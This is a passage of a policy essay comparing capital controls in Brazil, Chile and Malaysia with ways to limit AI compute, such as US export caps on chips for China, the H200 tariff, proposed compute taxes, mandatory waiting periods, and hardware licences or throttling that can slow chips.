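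There was a wider gap at the bottom of the range. Chips below the performance threshold for export controls did not count, and Rhodium Group gives the H20 as an example. A country could have imported 330,000 H20s, with as much TPP as its entire allocation and nearly eight times the memory bandwidth of 50,000 H100s, and still had the whole 790 million left. (Linking that many weaker chips for one training run would have been expensive, but they would have been very good at running finished models.)

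Whether a fixed cap on computing power tightens or loosens over time depends on what it is compared with. In absolute terms, it would loosen a great deal if training kept becoming two and a half times more efficient each year. A given set of chips at the end of 2027 could then produce a model that would have taken nearly 16 times as much computing power at the start of 2025. China's investor quotas were similar, since a fund could grow richer within its quota without bringing in another dollar.

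The cap would have tightened relative to what leading developers use. BIS raised the allowance for a vetted operator eightfold over the three years to match the growth it expected in the largest clusters, but kept the country allocation fixed. A country's allocation was a quarter larger than one such operator's allowance at the start of 2025, and would have been less than a sixth of it by 2027.

A developer that obtained all 50,000 H100s in the allocation and ran them for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* estimates that 10²⁶ FLOP was roughly double the amount used to train the most advanced models at the time. So in early 2025 a middle-group country could have matched the leaders if it had put its entire allocation into one project. Two or three years later, a project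 of the same size would probably have been well behind.

### A cap that moves with American sales

In January 2026 BIS adopted a cap that depends on domestic shipments instead of a fixed number. It is part of the rule, described in the last section, on exports of H200-class chips from the United States to China and Macau. For BIS to consider an application case by case, the exporter must show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The rule's introduction states the limit in terms of shipments, which gives the same result because every item of a given product has the same TPP. Comparing amounts of the same product avoids most of the Framework's problems with units.

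If American customers have bought a million H200s, the ceiling for China and Macau is 500,000. That is 7.9 billion TPP, ten times what the Framework would have let Switzerland buy under ordinary licences in three years. The ceiling is half of American purchases of the same chip, so it can be a much smaller share of total American computing power. If Americans have also bought two million B200s, which are too fast to qualify, the Chinese ceiling is about 9 percent of the American total for the two chips. But each product below the limits has its own ceiling, and the ceilings add up.

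Indonesia similarly limits banks' foreign borrowing to a share of their capital. A ratio cap needs no revision when the market grows. A bank's capital can fall after a bad year, but the sales figure in the Bureau of Industry and Security's formula cannot fall, because it counts all American sales from the day the product first shipped to commercial customers in the United States until the date of the application. If Americans stop buying H200s because something better has come out, the ceiling for China stays at 500,000. The ceiling is therefore close to zero when a product is new and high by the time it is old.

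Because the cap is half of a chip's American sales, it also discourages chips designed for the Chinese market, such as the H20, which have negligible sales in the United States. The rule also requires a chip to have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Taken literally, the two conditions exclude any chip made only for China from the case-by-case review, however weak the chip is.

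BIS can still refuse a licence to an exporter that stays under 50 percent. The exporter must also certify that its exports to China won't delay any existing or new order from customers in the United States for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal delivery times. It must also certify that it will not take up capacity at foundries (the factories that make chips for companies such as Nvidia and AMD) that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users.

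An exporter can easily satisfy both conditions with finished H200s that no American wants, but less easily if it has to order new ones from a fully booked foundry. Strong American demand for the H200 raises the 50 percent ceiling, but strong American demand for advanced chips in general reduces the spare capacity that exports may use. In a boom, both are likely to happen at once, and the supply certificates may then stop exports long before they reach the ceiling.

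The ratio is fairly easy to audit, because Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped and to whom. The foundry certificate depends on what a factory would have made if it had not made H200s for China, which no sales record can show. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It expected the rule to bring only about 100 extra applications a year, so it should at least be able to examine each one closely.

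### Arguments for and against

Martin Weitzman argued in 1974 that a regulator should fix a quantity and let the price adjust if harm rises steeply once an activity passes some level, because the wrong quantity then does more damage than the wrong price. People who think the danger from AI comes mainly from very large training runs can make the same argument for capping compute. A cap would limit even a rich developer that could pay a tax and carry on. The argument's weakness is that officials cap something they can count, such as licensed total processing performance (TPP), while the danger depends on what developers can do with it.

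The Biden administration made a more practical case, arguing that 50,000 advanced GPUs would serve a country's government, health services and local businesses, and that the limit reduced the risk of chips being diverted elsewhere. Larger buyers could have more if they accepted stricter security, so the cap was partly a way to push them into the vetting scheme. The offer of a doubled allocation also gave foreign governments a reason to negotiate.

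Industry disliked both the limits and the paperwork. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the rule "sweeping" and "interventionist" because it governed where chips went and how owners secured them, as well as how many they could buy. Perkins Coie thought the export controls were arguably the most complex ever issued. The paperwork would have been light for most customers, such as hospitals and banks, because they would have needed only the small-order exemption, which required a signed statement and no licence. But a new cloud company in Brazil would have had to choose between a limited national allocation and an expensive vetting process.

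Chip companies also feared losing sales to foreign competitors. MP-IDSA doubted that American chipmakers would suffer much, because the caps would move demand to data centres in allied countries, which would buy the same American chips. This argument is strongest when chips are so scarce that the manufacturer can sell everything it makes. If supply catches up with demand, capped customers are more likely to switch to a competitor, provided it makes a chip good enough to replace Nvidia's.

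Friendly countries objected to being placed in the middle group. The Diplomat found it surprising that the United States would limit countries it did not regard as adversaries, and noted that the American company xAI had just finished a single data centre with 100,000 chips, twice the cap for a whole country. MP-IDSA observed that Singapore, a trusted partner, was in the same group as Yemen, but conceded that most countries in the group needed less than their allocation. India's main public project at the time was a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, a fifth of what its allocation would have allowed.

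For most of the 120 countries, the cap would have been too high to restrain anyone, like China's $300 billion ceiling in 2019. It would have affected the few that planned to host very large data centres. The rest objected mostly over status and the future, but governments do consider the future when they decide whose chips to depend on. MP-IDSA warned that the limits might speed up efforts to develop alternatives at home.

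Economists object to quotas in general because scarcity makes the right to buy valuable and the government gives that value away. Suppose an H100 sells for $30,000 in the United States, and buyers in a capped country would pay $45,000 for one. Licence holders can make up to $15,000 a chip, or $750 million on 50,000 chips. Companies will then spend money lobbying for licences or getting round the cap. The chips may also go to the buyers who apply first rather than those with the best use for them.

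A government can avoid part of this by auctioning the quota, so that the $15,000 goes to the treasury and the chips go to whoever values them most. An auction is less suitable if the aim is to restrain large developers, because they would usually be the highest bidders. A government can also combine a cap with a charge, as the United States has done with a 25 percent charge on the same chips that it limits to half of American sales.

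The choice between a fixed cap and a ratio also depends on what the limit is for, and people disagree about that. A ratio lets exports grow whenever American sales grow, even if the chips are becoming more dangerous in the wrong hands. BIS wanted its rule to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States, and a ratio is reasonable for that purpose because only the gap between the two countries matters. Someone who wants to keep every developer below a certain level of capability would need a fixed cap that officials kept lowering. That cap would also have to apply to developers in the United States, because neither rule limits what they buy at home.

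## Can a tax slow the flow?

A government can add a charge to each transaction, rather than cap the amount, and let buyers decide how much to buy. Brazil charged foreign investors this way between 2009 and 2013, and it changed the rate and coverage so often that economists could study how capital flows changed after each step. The United States has since put charges on some AI chips sold to China, but China's own import limits make their effect hard to see.

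### Brazil's tax on foreign money

After the 2008 financial crisis, interest rates were very low in rich countries and high in Brazil, where the central bank's rate had reached 12.5 percent by July 2011. An investor could borrow dollars, exchange them for reais, buy Brazilian bonds and keep the difference in interest, provided the real didn't fall. So much money arrived that the real climbed and exporters struggled. Guido Mantega, the finance minister, said the government wanted to prevent the real from rising excessively.

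Brazil already had a general tax on financial transactions, and the government could change its rate by decree, without a vote in Congress. It usually announced an increase after the market had closed and applied it the next business day, which left investors little time to rush in. Chamon and Garcia (2015), in *Capital controls in Brazil*, list these among the main changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
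| October 2009 | 2 percent on foreign money entering shares and bonds |
| October 2010 | Rate for bonds rises to 4 percent, then to 6 percent two weeks later |
| March–April 2011 | 6 percent on Brazilian firms' foreign loans of less than one year, soon extended to less than two |
| September 2011 | 1 percent on the full value of currency derivatives that bet on the real |
| December 2011 | Tax on money entering shares falls to zero |
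| March 2012 | Tax on foreign loans extended to those of less than five years |
| June 2013 | Taxes on bonds and derivatives fall to zero |

Investors paid the tax on bonds and shares once, when they exchanged their money for reais, so the longer they stayed invested, the less it reduced their annual return. Suppose an investor pays $6 in tax to put $100 into bonds that yield 6 percent a year. After one year the bonds are worth $106, which is what the investor spent, so the return is zero. After five years they are worth about $134, a return of 4.8 percent a year.

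Brazilian borrowers' behavior fits this arithmetic. Before the tax on foreign loans, half of the new borrowing was for less than a year. Once the government had taxed loans of up to two years, 97 percent of new borrowing was for more than two years. Dollar interest rates were so low that borrowers could avoid the tax cheaply by borrowing for longer. The tax succeeded in reducing the risk of lenders suddenly leaving. It was much less successful at keeping dollars out, although the average volume of loans did fall.

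The evidence on volume for shares and bonds comes mainly from Forbes, Fratzscher and colleagues (2012), in *Bubble Thy Neighbor*. They used monthly data on mutual funds from January 2006 to July 2011 and compared the share of each fund group's money that was in Brazil with Brazil's weight in the index the funds followed. Without the 6 percent tax, they estimate, funds specialising in emerging markets would have held 3 to 5 percent more in Brazil, and global share funds 17 to 20 percent more. If all foreign investors in shares and bonds responded the same way, they would have held $28–32 billion more, or 5 to 6 percent of what foreigners held there at the end of 2009. This scaling is rough because the data leave out banks and hedge funds, which could respond differently.

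More than half of the estimated effect came through share funds, even though the 2010 increases applied only to bonds. The researchers interviewed 15 groups of investors before analysing the data, and some investors read the controls as a sign that the government might do worse later. A tax can therefore deter people who don't pay it. Some of the money went elsewhere, particularly to countries whose exports depended on growth in China, while funds cut their holdings in countries that seemed likely to copy Brazil.

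At first the tax had little effect on the exchange rate, its main target. Chamon and Garcia looked at daily movements around each announcement, allowing for other influences on the real, and found no strong effect from the measures of 2009, 2010 and early 2011. Investors could still bet on the real through derivatives, paying tax only on the deposit that the exchange required. The 1 percent charge of September 2011 applied to the full value of the bet, and the real then fell by between 4 and 10 percent. But the central bank had made a surprise cut in interest rates two weeks before the charge took effect, so the charge may not have caused all of the fall. Jinjarak and colleagues compared Brazil with a weighted mix of other countries and found no effect on either flows or the exchange rate.

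Brazilian companies bore part of the cost of the controls. *The Real Effects of Capital Controls* (Alfaro, Chari and Kanczuk, 2014) found that Brazilian companies' shares fell on average after the government announced controls, which suggests that investors expected the companies to pay more for capital. Large firms and the biggest exporters seem to have suffered less than firms that depended on outside finance.

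Revenue from the tax on inflows rose from 1.4 billion reais in 2009 to 5.4 billion in 2010. This is a bad sign for a tax meant to discourage inflows, because the government collects it only on the inflows that still happen.

### Two charges on chips for China

The US government first tried to take a share of chip sales in August 2025. It would allow Nvidia and AMD to sell certain AI chips (for Nvidia, the H20) to approved Chinese buyers in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds. At the end of that month Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025).

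For the H20, the licence requirement mattered far more than the tax. Nvidia earned about $60 million from H20s under the August licences, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026. A 15% tax on that comes to $9 million. When the government began requiring licences for the H20 in April, Nvidia had to take a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

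In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the faster H200 to approved customers in China, subject to a 25 percent charge. This time the government found a roundabout legal form for the charge. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the shortest route to China doesn't pass through the United States. But the January 2026 rule from BIS offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, after an American laboratory has tested a sample there. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the country first, and a presidential proclamation puts a 25 percent tariff on them when they arrive. Covington (2026), a law firm, pointed out the connection between the rule and the tariff soon after they appeared.

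The US Constitution forbids the obvious alternative, a tax on the export itself: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it rose with the value of the cargo, which made it a tax rather than a fee for using the harbour. A 25 percent cut of sales would have the same weakness. The 2018 law on export controls also bars the government from charging fees for licence applications. These limits are the most likely reason for the detour, though a court could still judge the tariff by its purpose rather than its form.

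The proclamation exempts nearly every American use of the chips, including data centres, research, startups and government. Importers can normally reclaim a duty if they re-export the goods, but they can't reclaim this one. The tariff therefore applies in practice only to chips on their way abroad, and developers in the United States don't pay it.

The tariff is also very narrow. Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the two ranges it covers. One runs from 14,000 to 17,500 TPP with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s, which covers the H200, and the other fits AMD's MI325X just as closely. The H100 is as fast at arithmetic and qualifies for the same case-by-case review, but its memory is too slow for the tariff to apply. A Chinese developer that trains models and cares mostly about arithmetic speed could ask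 for H100s to avoid the tariff, much as Brazilian firms borrowed for three years instead of one.

Pillsbury pointed out another possible way to avoid the tariff. US customs rules let companies import goods for testing without paying duty if they post a bond and re-export the goods within a set time. Nvidia nevertheless told its shareholders that any H200 shipped under the new licences would be subject to the tariff.

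### What happened to the sales

Beijing was discouraging purchases before Washington issued the first licence. In January 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for universities. In February Washington licensed small amounts for specific customers, and by May it had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

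The first H200 deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. Each company's US licence seems to have allowed up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting shipment (Reuters, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, published by AsiaOne, 2026).

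Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion revenue. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but did not explain why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

Nvidia disclosed $2.4 billion in sales but not the duty on them. If it declared the chips to customs at the price its customers paid, the 25 percent duty would be $600 million. The estimated stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would suggest a far larger sum, but at $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys only 80,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the chips as sold, or the stockpile estimate, which came from two unnamed people, may be too high.

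It is hard to tell whether the tariff itself reduced sales. Chamon and Garcia faced a similar problem in Brazil. Nobody knows how much money would have come in without the tax, so they looked at price gaps instead. If a control keeps buyers and sellers apart, the same asset should cost more on one side than on the other. For example, receipts for shares in the oil company Petrobras traded in New York at a premium of up to about 2 percent over the shares in São Paulo, close to the tax that their buyers avoided.

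The price gap for H200s is much larger. By the end of October, someone in mainland China was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. A 25 percent duty can't explain a tripling. The shortage came mostly from limits on quantity, and Beijing's limit was the tighter one at that point. China's import policy also resembles Brazil's tax more than the American tariff does, because China and Brazil were each limiting an inflow they thought harmful to their own economies. Chinese officials wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips and keep the H200s for training.

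Companies found substitutes too. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US export rules allow. The order came to more than $35 billion at list price, nearly 15 times the quarter's licensed sales.

### Prices and quantities

With a tax, officials know what an extra chip will cost and have to guess how many buyers will want. A cap does the reverse. In his 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman worked out which mistake is worse when officials don't know how much the activity is worth to the people doing it. If the value of an extra unit and the harm it does both follow straight lines, then for an activity such as buying chips his result can be written as:

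advantage of the tax over the cap = σ² × (b − h) ÷ 2b²

Here b is how quickly the next chip's value to buyers falls as they buy more, h is how quickly the harm from the next chip rises, and σ² measures how far off the officials' estimate of that value is likely to be. The tax is better than the cap if b is larger than h, and worse if b is smaller.

Suppose officials want buyers to stop at 100,000 chips and set a tax equal to the harm done by the 100,000th. Beyond that point, the value of one more chip to buyers falls by $2,000 for every 10,000 bought. But the officials have underestimated the value of each chip by $6,000, so buyers take 130,000 despite the tax. If the harm from one more chip rises by only $500 for every 10,000 bought, the extra 30,000 chips bring $67.5 million more in value than in harm, a gain that a cap of 100,000 would have prevented. If the harm rises by $5,000 for every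 10,000, the extra chips cause $135 million more in harm than they bring in value.

A cap is therefore preferable if the main worry is a few enormous training runs, but the case for a tax is stronger if the harm comes from many smaller uses that are each about equally harmful. Nobody has measured either slope for compute. A national total is also a poor guide to the danger from very large runs, because 100,000 chips in one building are more alarming than 130,000 spread over fifty companies.

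### Two buyers, one tax

Forbes and colleagues found that investors differed greatly in how much they minded Brazil's tax. A stock investor who expected to earn 10 to 15 percent considered a 2 percent tax negligible. A 6 percent tax would take the whole year's profit of a bond investor who expected to earn 6 percent. AI developers and other chip buyers also differ in how much they would mind a tax, probably by more than these investors did.

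Suppose two buyers can get H200s for $30,000 each. The first is a cloud company that expects to earn $33,000 from renting out each chip, after its other costs. The second is an AI developer that wants to train a leading model and would pay up to $60,000 per chip. A 25 percent tariff, passed on in full, raises the price to $37,500. The cloud company would lose $4,500 on each chip, so it buys none. The developer still buys because the price is below its limit.

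With a fixed budget of $3 billion, the developer gets 80,000 chips instead of 100,000, but it gets all 100,000 if its investors or its government will add another $750 million. The tax would have to exceed 100 percent before this developer stopped buying, and a tax that high would already have driven out nearly every other buyer. This is a serious flaw if the purpose is safety, because the remaining buyer is the one most likely to train a dangerous model.

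Nvidia could also absorb the tariff instead of raising its prices. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 71 percent in the year to January 2026. At that margin, Nvidia would have about $21,300 left from a $30,000 chip after production costs, so it could pay a $7,500 duty and still make a large profit. The tax would then move money from Nvidia to the US Treasury without slowing any Chinese developer.

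Even when the buyer bears the whole tax, better algorithms soon make up for it. If training keeps becoming two and a half times more efficient each year, a developer with a fixed budget that loses a fifth of its compute to a 25 percent tax can reach the same result about three months later than it otherwise would have, and the delay doesn't grow. To hold the developer at the same capability, the tax would have to keep rising, to 150 percent after one year and 525 percent after two. Brazil tripled its tax on bonds within a year, but that only raised the rate from 2 percent to 6 percent.

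### Taxing all compute

The tariff on H200s affects only foreign buyers. Some proposed taxes would also apply to developers in the United States, usually to raise money. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" in an interview with the news site Axios. The government would take perhaps 3 percent of what a company earned each time someone used its model, and redistribute it. Amodei was worried about AI replacing office workers, and the tax would share the gains with people who lost their jobs.

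A tax meant to raise revenue works best if it changes behaviour as little as possible. The rate should be low and the base wide, so that companies keep selling tokens and the government keeps collecting. A tax meant to slow development needs a rate high enough to make developers cancel projects, and if it succeeds completely, it raises nothing. Officials who come to depend on the revenue may also be reluctant to raise the rate that far.

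The two purposes also call for taxes on different things. Most of the harm that worries supporters of a slowdown comes from training ever more capable models, but a token tax falls on selling access to finished ones. A developer that trained a very powerful model and kept it for its own research would owe no token tax. The World Economic Forum's comparison with carbon markets, which favours putting a price on risky development, suggests a charge on training runs instead.

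A tax on computing power would have to be steep to deter a well-funded developer. If H100 chips rent for $3 an hour each and run at 40 percent of their top speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $210 million. A 25 percent tax would add $53 million. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia alone put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, including developers that buy its chips. The tax would be a minor expense for a developer with backers of that size, but it might force a university laboratory or a small company to abandon the same run.

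## Is there a counterpart to minimum stays and reserve requirements?

Brazil charged foreign bond buyers a one-time tax, so its cost per year was highest for those who left soonest. Governments also have two tools that target the length of stay directly. A minimum stay requires investors to keep their money in the country for a set period. An unremunerated reserve requirement lets them leave whenever they like, but when they invest, they must deposit part of the money, without interest, for a fixed period.

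Both tools are meant for money that can leave suddenly. If a country's firms must repay foreign lenders $10 billion within three months, the lenders can demand all of it during a panic. If repayment of the same debt is spread evenly over ten years, they can demand only about $250 million in any three months.

### Chile's deposit

In June 1991 high interest rates were drawing dollars into Chile and pushing up the peso. The central bank began requiring borrowers to deposit 20 percent of every new foreign loan with it, without interest. At first the deposit lasted as long as the loan, but never less than three months or more than a year. In 1992 the bank raised the share to 30 percent and fixed the period at one year for all loans, however short.

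The fixed period made short loans expensive. Suppose a firm borrows $100 abroad at 5 percent, deposits $30 and invests the other $70. Over a year it pays $1.50 in interest on the $30, which earns nothing. That adds 2.1 percent to the cost of the $70. A firm that invests for only three months still has to leave the $30 with the central bank for a year, so its investment has to earn the same $1.50 in a quarter of the time. De Gregorio, Edwards and Valdés (2000), in *Controls on Capital Inflows*, give an approximate formula for the yearly cost:

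cost ≈ i × u/(1 − u) × H/h

Here i is the interest rate, u the share deposited, H the length of the deposit and h how long the investor stays. With i at 5 percent, u at 30 percent and H at 12 months, the results are:

| Length of stay | Calculation | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% × 0.3/0.7 × 12/3 | 8.6% |
| 1 year | 5% × 0.3/0.7 × 12/12 | 2.1% |
| 5 years | 5% × 0.3/0.7 × 12/60 | 0.4% |

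The exact calculation, with compound interest, gives 8.8 percent for three months, so the shortcut is close. (A table in the paper makes the shortcut look much too high for short stays, but its columns seem to assume different interest rates.)

De Gregorio and colleagues compared quarterly capital flows from 1988 to 1998 with the cost of the deposit, controlling for interest rates and other influences. They estimate that the deposit reduced short-term inflows by between 0.5 and 1 percent of GDP per quarter, but they found no significant effect on total inflows. They also found a shift from short loans to long ones in a second model, which used monthly data.

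Even the evidence on maturity is disputed. According to Chile's central bank, the short-term share of foreign debt fell from 19 percent in 1990 to 5 percent in 1997. But the IMF pointed to figures from the Bank for International Settlements and the World Bank that suggest the share rose sharply. De Gregorio and colleagues read the Bank for International Settlements' data as showing a decline, but they concede that some borrowers may have relabelled short loans as long ones.

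The central bank had to keep fixing the rule. Until 1995, for example, borrowers could make the deposit in yen, which cost them less because Japanese interest rates were lower. The rule burdened small firms most, since they couldn't borrow for long periods abroad. In 1998, when investors were selling pesos, the central bank cut the requirement to 10 percent in June and to zero in September.

Other countries have since used the same tool. The IMF's 2020 list includes Argentina, which from 2005 until 2016 required a 30 percent deposit held for 365 days, and Iceland, which introduced a 40 percent deposit held for 12 months in 2016 and cut it to zero in 2019. IMF staff had seen no surge of money into Iceland that needed to be limited.

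### Malaysia's twelve-month wait

Chile also had a minimum stay. Foreign investors had to wait three years before taking their capital home, a period shortened to one year in 1992. Malaysia went further in September 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, and imposed a waiting period on money already in the country.

Speculators were borrowing Malaysia's currency, the ringgit, outside the country to bet that it would fall, and offshore lenders were paying 20 to 40 percent interest on ringgit deposits. The government banned this offshore trading. To prevent a rush of money out of the country, it also barred foreigners for 12 months from withdrawing money they had invested in securities. The controls did not apply to foreign-owned factories and other direct investment.

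Everyone's wait would have ended at the same time, in September 1999, which risked a sudden outflow. Partly to avoid this, the government replaced the ban in February 1999 with a levy on withdrawals, which was lower the longer investors kept their money in the country.

Economists disagree about whether Malaysia's controls helped, since South Korea and Thailand recovered at about the same time without them. Kaplan and Rodrik (2001) argue in *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?* that this comparison is unfair because Malaysia's crisis peaked later. When they compared each country's first year after its own change of policy, they found that Malaysia recovered faster. A comparison over the same calendar months was generally less favourable to Malaysia.

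### Why a longer stay does not slow a developer

A government that applied Chile's or Malaysia's rule directly to compute would mostly get the wrong result. In finance the danger is that money leaves, but someone who wants to slow an AI developer worries about what it does with compute while it has it. Requiring the compute to stay longer would give the developer more time to use it.

If a government set a minimum rental of one year for AI chips, a laboratory that needed 10,000 H100s for 90 days would have to rent them for the whole year. At $3 an hour per chip, its bill would rise from $65 million to $263 million, and it would get 87.6 million GPU-hours instead of 21.6 million. If it couldn't afford the year, it wouldn't train its model. The rule wouldn't affect a large developer that already keeps its chips busy all year.

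A reserve requirement on chips works badly for a different reason. It amounts to a cap on use, because nobody can store an unused GPU-hour. Chile's borrowers got their deposits back in full and lost only the interest, $1.50 on a loan of $100. A developer that had to leave 30 of every 100 new chips switched off for a year would also get its chips back, but it would have lost 30 of the 100 chip-years it could have used.

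The loss depends on how long the developer keeps the chips, as it depended in Chile on how long the money stayed. A developer that rents 100 chips for one year loses 30 percent of their computing, while one that buys chips and uses them for five years loses 6 percent. The rule would therefore encourage developers to buy instead of rent. Chile wanted its firms to have long-term money because foreign lenders couldn't withdraw it in a panic. But a government that may want to slow a developer later would least want it to have compute that nobody can withdraw.

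A useful counterpart would have to delay or limit what a developer does with its chips. Five measures come close:

| Measure | Nearest financial tool | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on resale or change of use | Minimum stay | Exists, in US export rules for foreign buyers |
| Waiting period before a larger training run | Minimum stay | Only proposed |
| Share of compute set aside for safety work | Reserve requirement | Voluntary pledges; a binding rule is only proposed |
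| Chip licences that expire unless renewed | Short-term loan | Designs without a working prototype |
| Chips that slow down on command | Tax with a variable rate | Simulated; nobody has built one |

### Rules about what developers do

Limits on resale are the most familiar of the five. A US export licence for advanced chips covers a particular buyer and purpose. A foreign company generally needs new permission to pass the chips on to another company or use them for something the licence doesn't cover. This keeps the chips where officials expect them, but doesn't limit how intensively the original buyer can use them. American companies that use chips at home don't need such a licence.

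A waiting period would apply to training runs rather than chips. A developer might have to wait six months after finishing one large run before starting a bigger one, to give the developer and outside testers time to examine the first model. The closest current law is probably the European Union's AI Act, which requires a developer to notify officials within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, but doesn't require it to wait for a reply. American merger law does impose a wait, usually 30 days after companies notify the government of a large deal.

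How much a wait would slow a developer depends on how much larger the next run is allowed to be. According to Ansari, the largest training runs double in size every six months, which means they quadruple every year. A rule that let runs triple every six months would allow ninefold growth a year, so it would not slow a developer who kept to the usual pace. Allowing only one doubling a year would halve the growth rate.

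During the wait, the developer could use its chips for experiments or sell access to its existing models. If training keeps becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year, a run that starts six months late would match a run with about 1.6 times as much compute at the original date, so the delayed model would be better than the one first planned.

A rule that a developer set aside a fixed share of its compute for safety work looks most like Chile's deposit, except that the compute does something useful. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. In 2023 a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton asked companies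 to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which is a share of money rather than compute.

A binding rule that diverted 20 percent of a developer's compute from building more capable models would delay the developer by about three months, the same delay a 25 percent tax would cause.

The effect of such a rule would depend heavily on which compute it covered and what counted as safety work. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had in July 2023, which would be only 5 percent of its total if its compute quadrupled. Safety work is even harder to define. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and also makes it a better product, so a developer could count much of its ordinary work towards the quota. It would have an incentive to do so, as Chilean borrowers did to relabel their loans.

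### Licences that expire

Engineers have proposed building a usage limit into the chip. The chip would hold an allowance of FLOP or hours, and would stop or slow down when the allowance ran out. The owner would need a new licence from a regulator or the manufacturer to continue. Owning a chip would then be more like renting one, or like having a short-term loan that the lender can decline to renew.

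*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes how this could work. Designers would scatter thousands of small security circuits among the parts of the chip that do its calculations. Each circuit starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on and produces a random number that it uses only once. The authority signs a licence for that number with a secret key. The circuit checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds to its allowance. If the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks the logic it controls and spoils the chip's calculations.

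The chip stops by default because a hidden chip might never receive an order to stop. Its owner could shield it from radio signals and keep it off the internet. With an expiring licence, the owner has to contact the authority to keep the chip working.

According to Ansari, each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. But Ansari classes the idea as technically plausible with no working prototype. A scheme described by the research organisation RAND would cut an expired chip to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping it. Intel already does something similar commercially, charging customers to switch on extra features in processors they have bought.

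*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls such licensing a "controllable pause button", but how quickly it can stop a developer depends on the size of each licence. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs 10²¹ FLOP in about 29 days. A developer that has just renewed a licence for that amount on each of 50,000 H100s can still perform 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the European threshold, after the regulator stops issuing new licences. Daily licences would reduce this to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but a fault at the licensing office could then shut down every hospital and bank that used the same kind of chip.

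Ansari considers politics a bigger obstacle than engineering, because many governments would refuse to depend on chips that another country could switch off. Some proposals would have several governments share the decision to switch off chips, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Slowing a chip on command

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) describes a way to slow a chip without stopping it. Ma and Forzani had in mind an AI model that misbehaves while running, but the same hardware could also be used to slow the chips of a developer that breaks a rule.

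Their design restricts the chip's internal memory. An AI chip keeps data it will soon need in a cache, a small, fast memory that all its processing cores share. Each core also has a fast memory of its own. If data arrive late or in small amounts, the cores have to wait. The researchers simulated an A100 and ran calculations with the dimensions of three openly available language models. They cut each resource to one-eighth, or made the delay eight times as long, and measured how far performance fell:

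| Restriction | Loss while reading a prompt | Loss while writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller shared cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay in the shared cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer responses from the shared cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer connections to the cores' own memory | 63% | 17% |

To slow a model throughout its work, an operator would therefore need at least two restrictions. Each would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements to the chip, which is negligible. While the chip was reading a prompt, its performance settled at the new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or less than 60 microseconds at the A100's speed. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds for the slowest case, which seems to be an error.) Six programs for other purposes, such as graphics and scientific computing, mostly slowed much less, except for one simulation that relies on the cores' own memory, although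 switching off cores slowed nearly everything.

The researchers simulated running finished models but not training them, and nobody has built the chip. Training also relies on large matrix multiplications like those used in reading a prompt, so a smaller cache would probably slow it too.

A slowdown of this kind is the closest technical match to a finance ministry raising a tax rate, because officials could adjust it within a day and reverse it. If they slowed a 90-day training run by 80 percent for 30 days while they investigated a problem, the developer would complete six days' worth of work in that time and finish 24 days late. It could avoid the delay only if it had five times as many chips ready to use.

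Ma and Forzani don't specify who would order a chip to slow down. The order would have to reach the chip from outside, and they acknowledge that someone might try to block it. A regulator could avoid this problem by combining the two designs, so that a chip slowed down whenever its licence expired.

### Chips already delivered

Border measures don't affect the chips a developer already has, which can be enough to train a very large model. At 40 percent of their top speed, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, roughly thirty times the European threshold.

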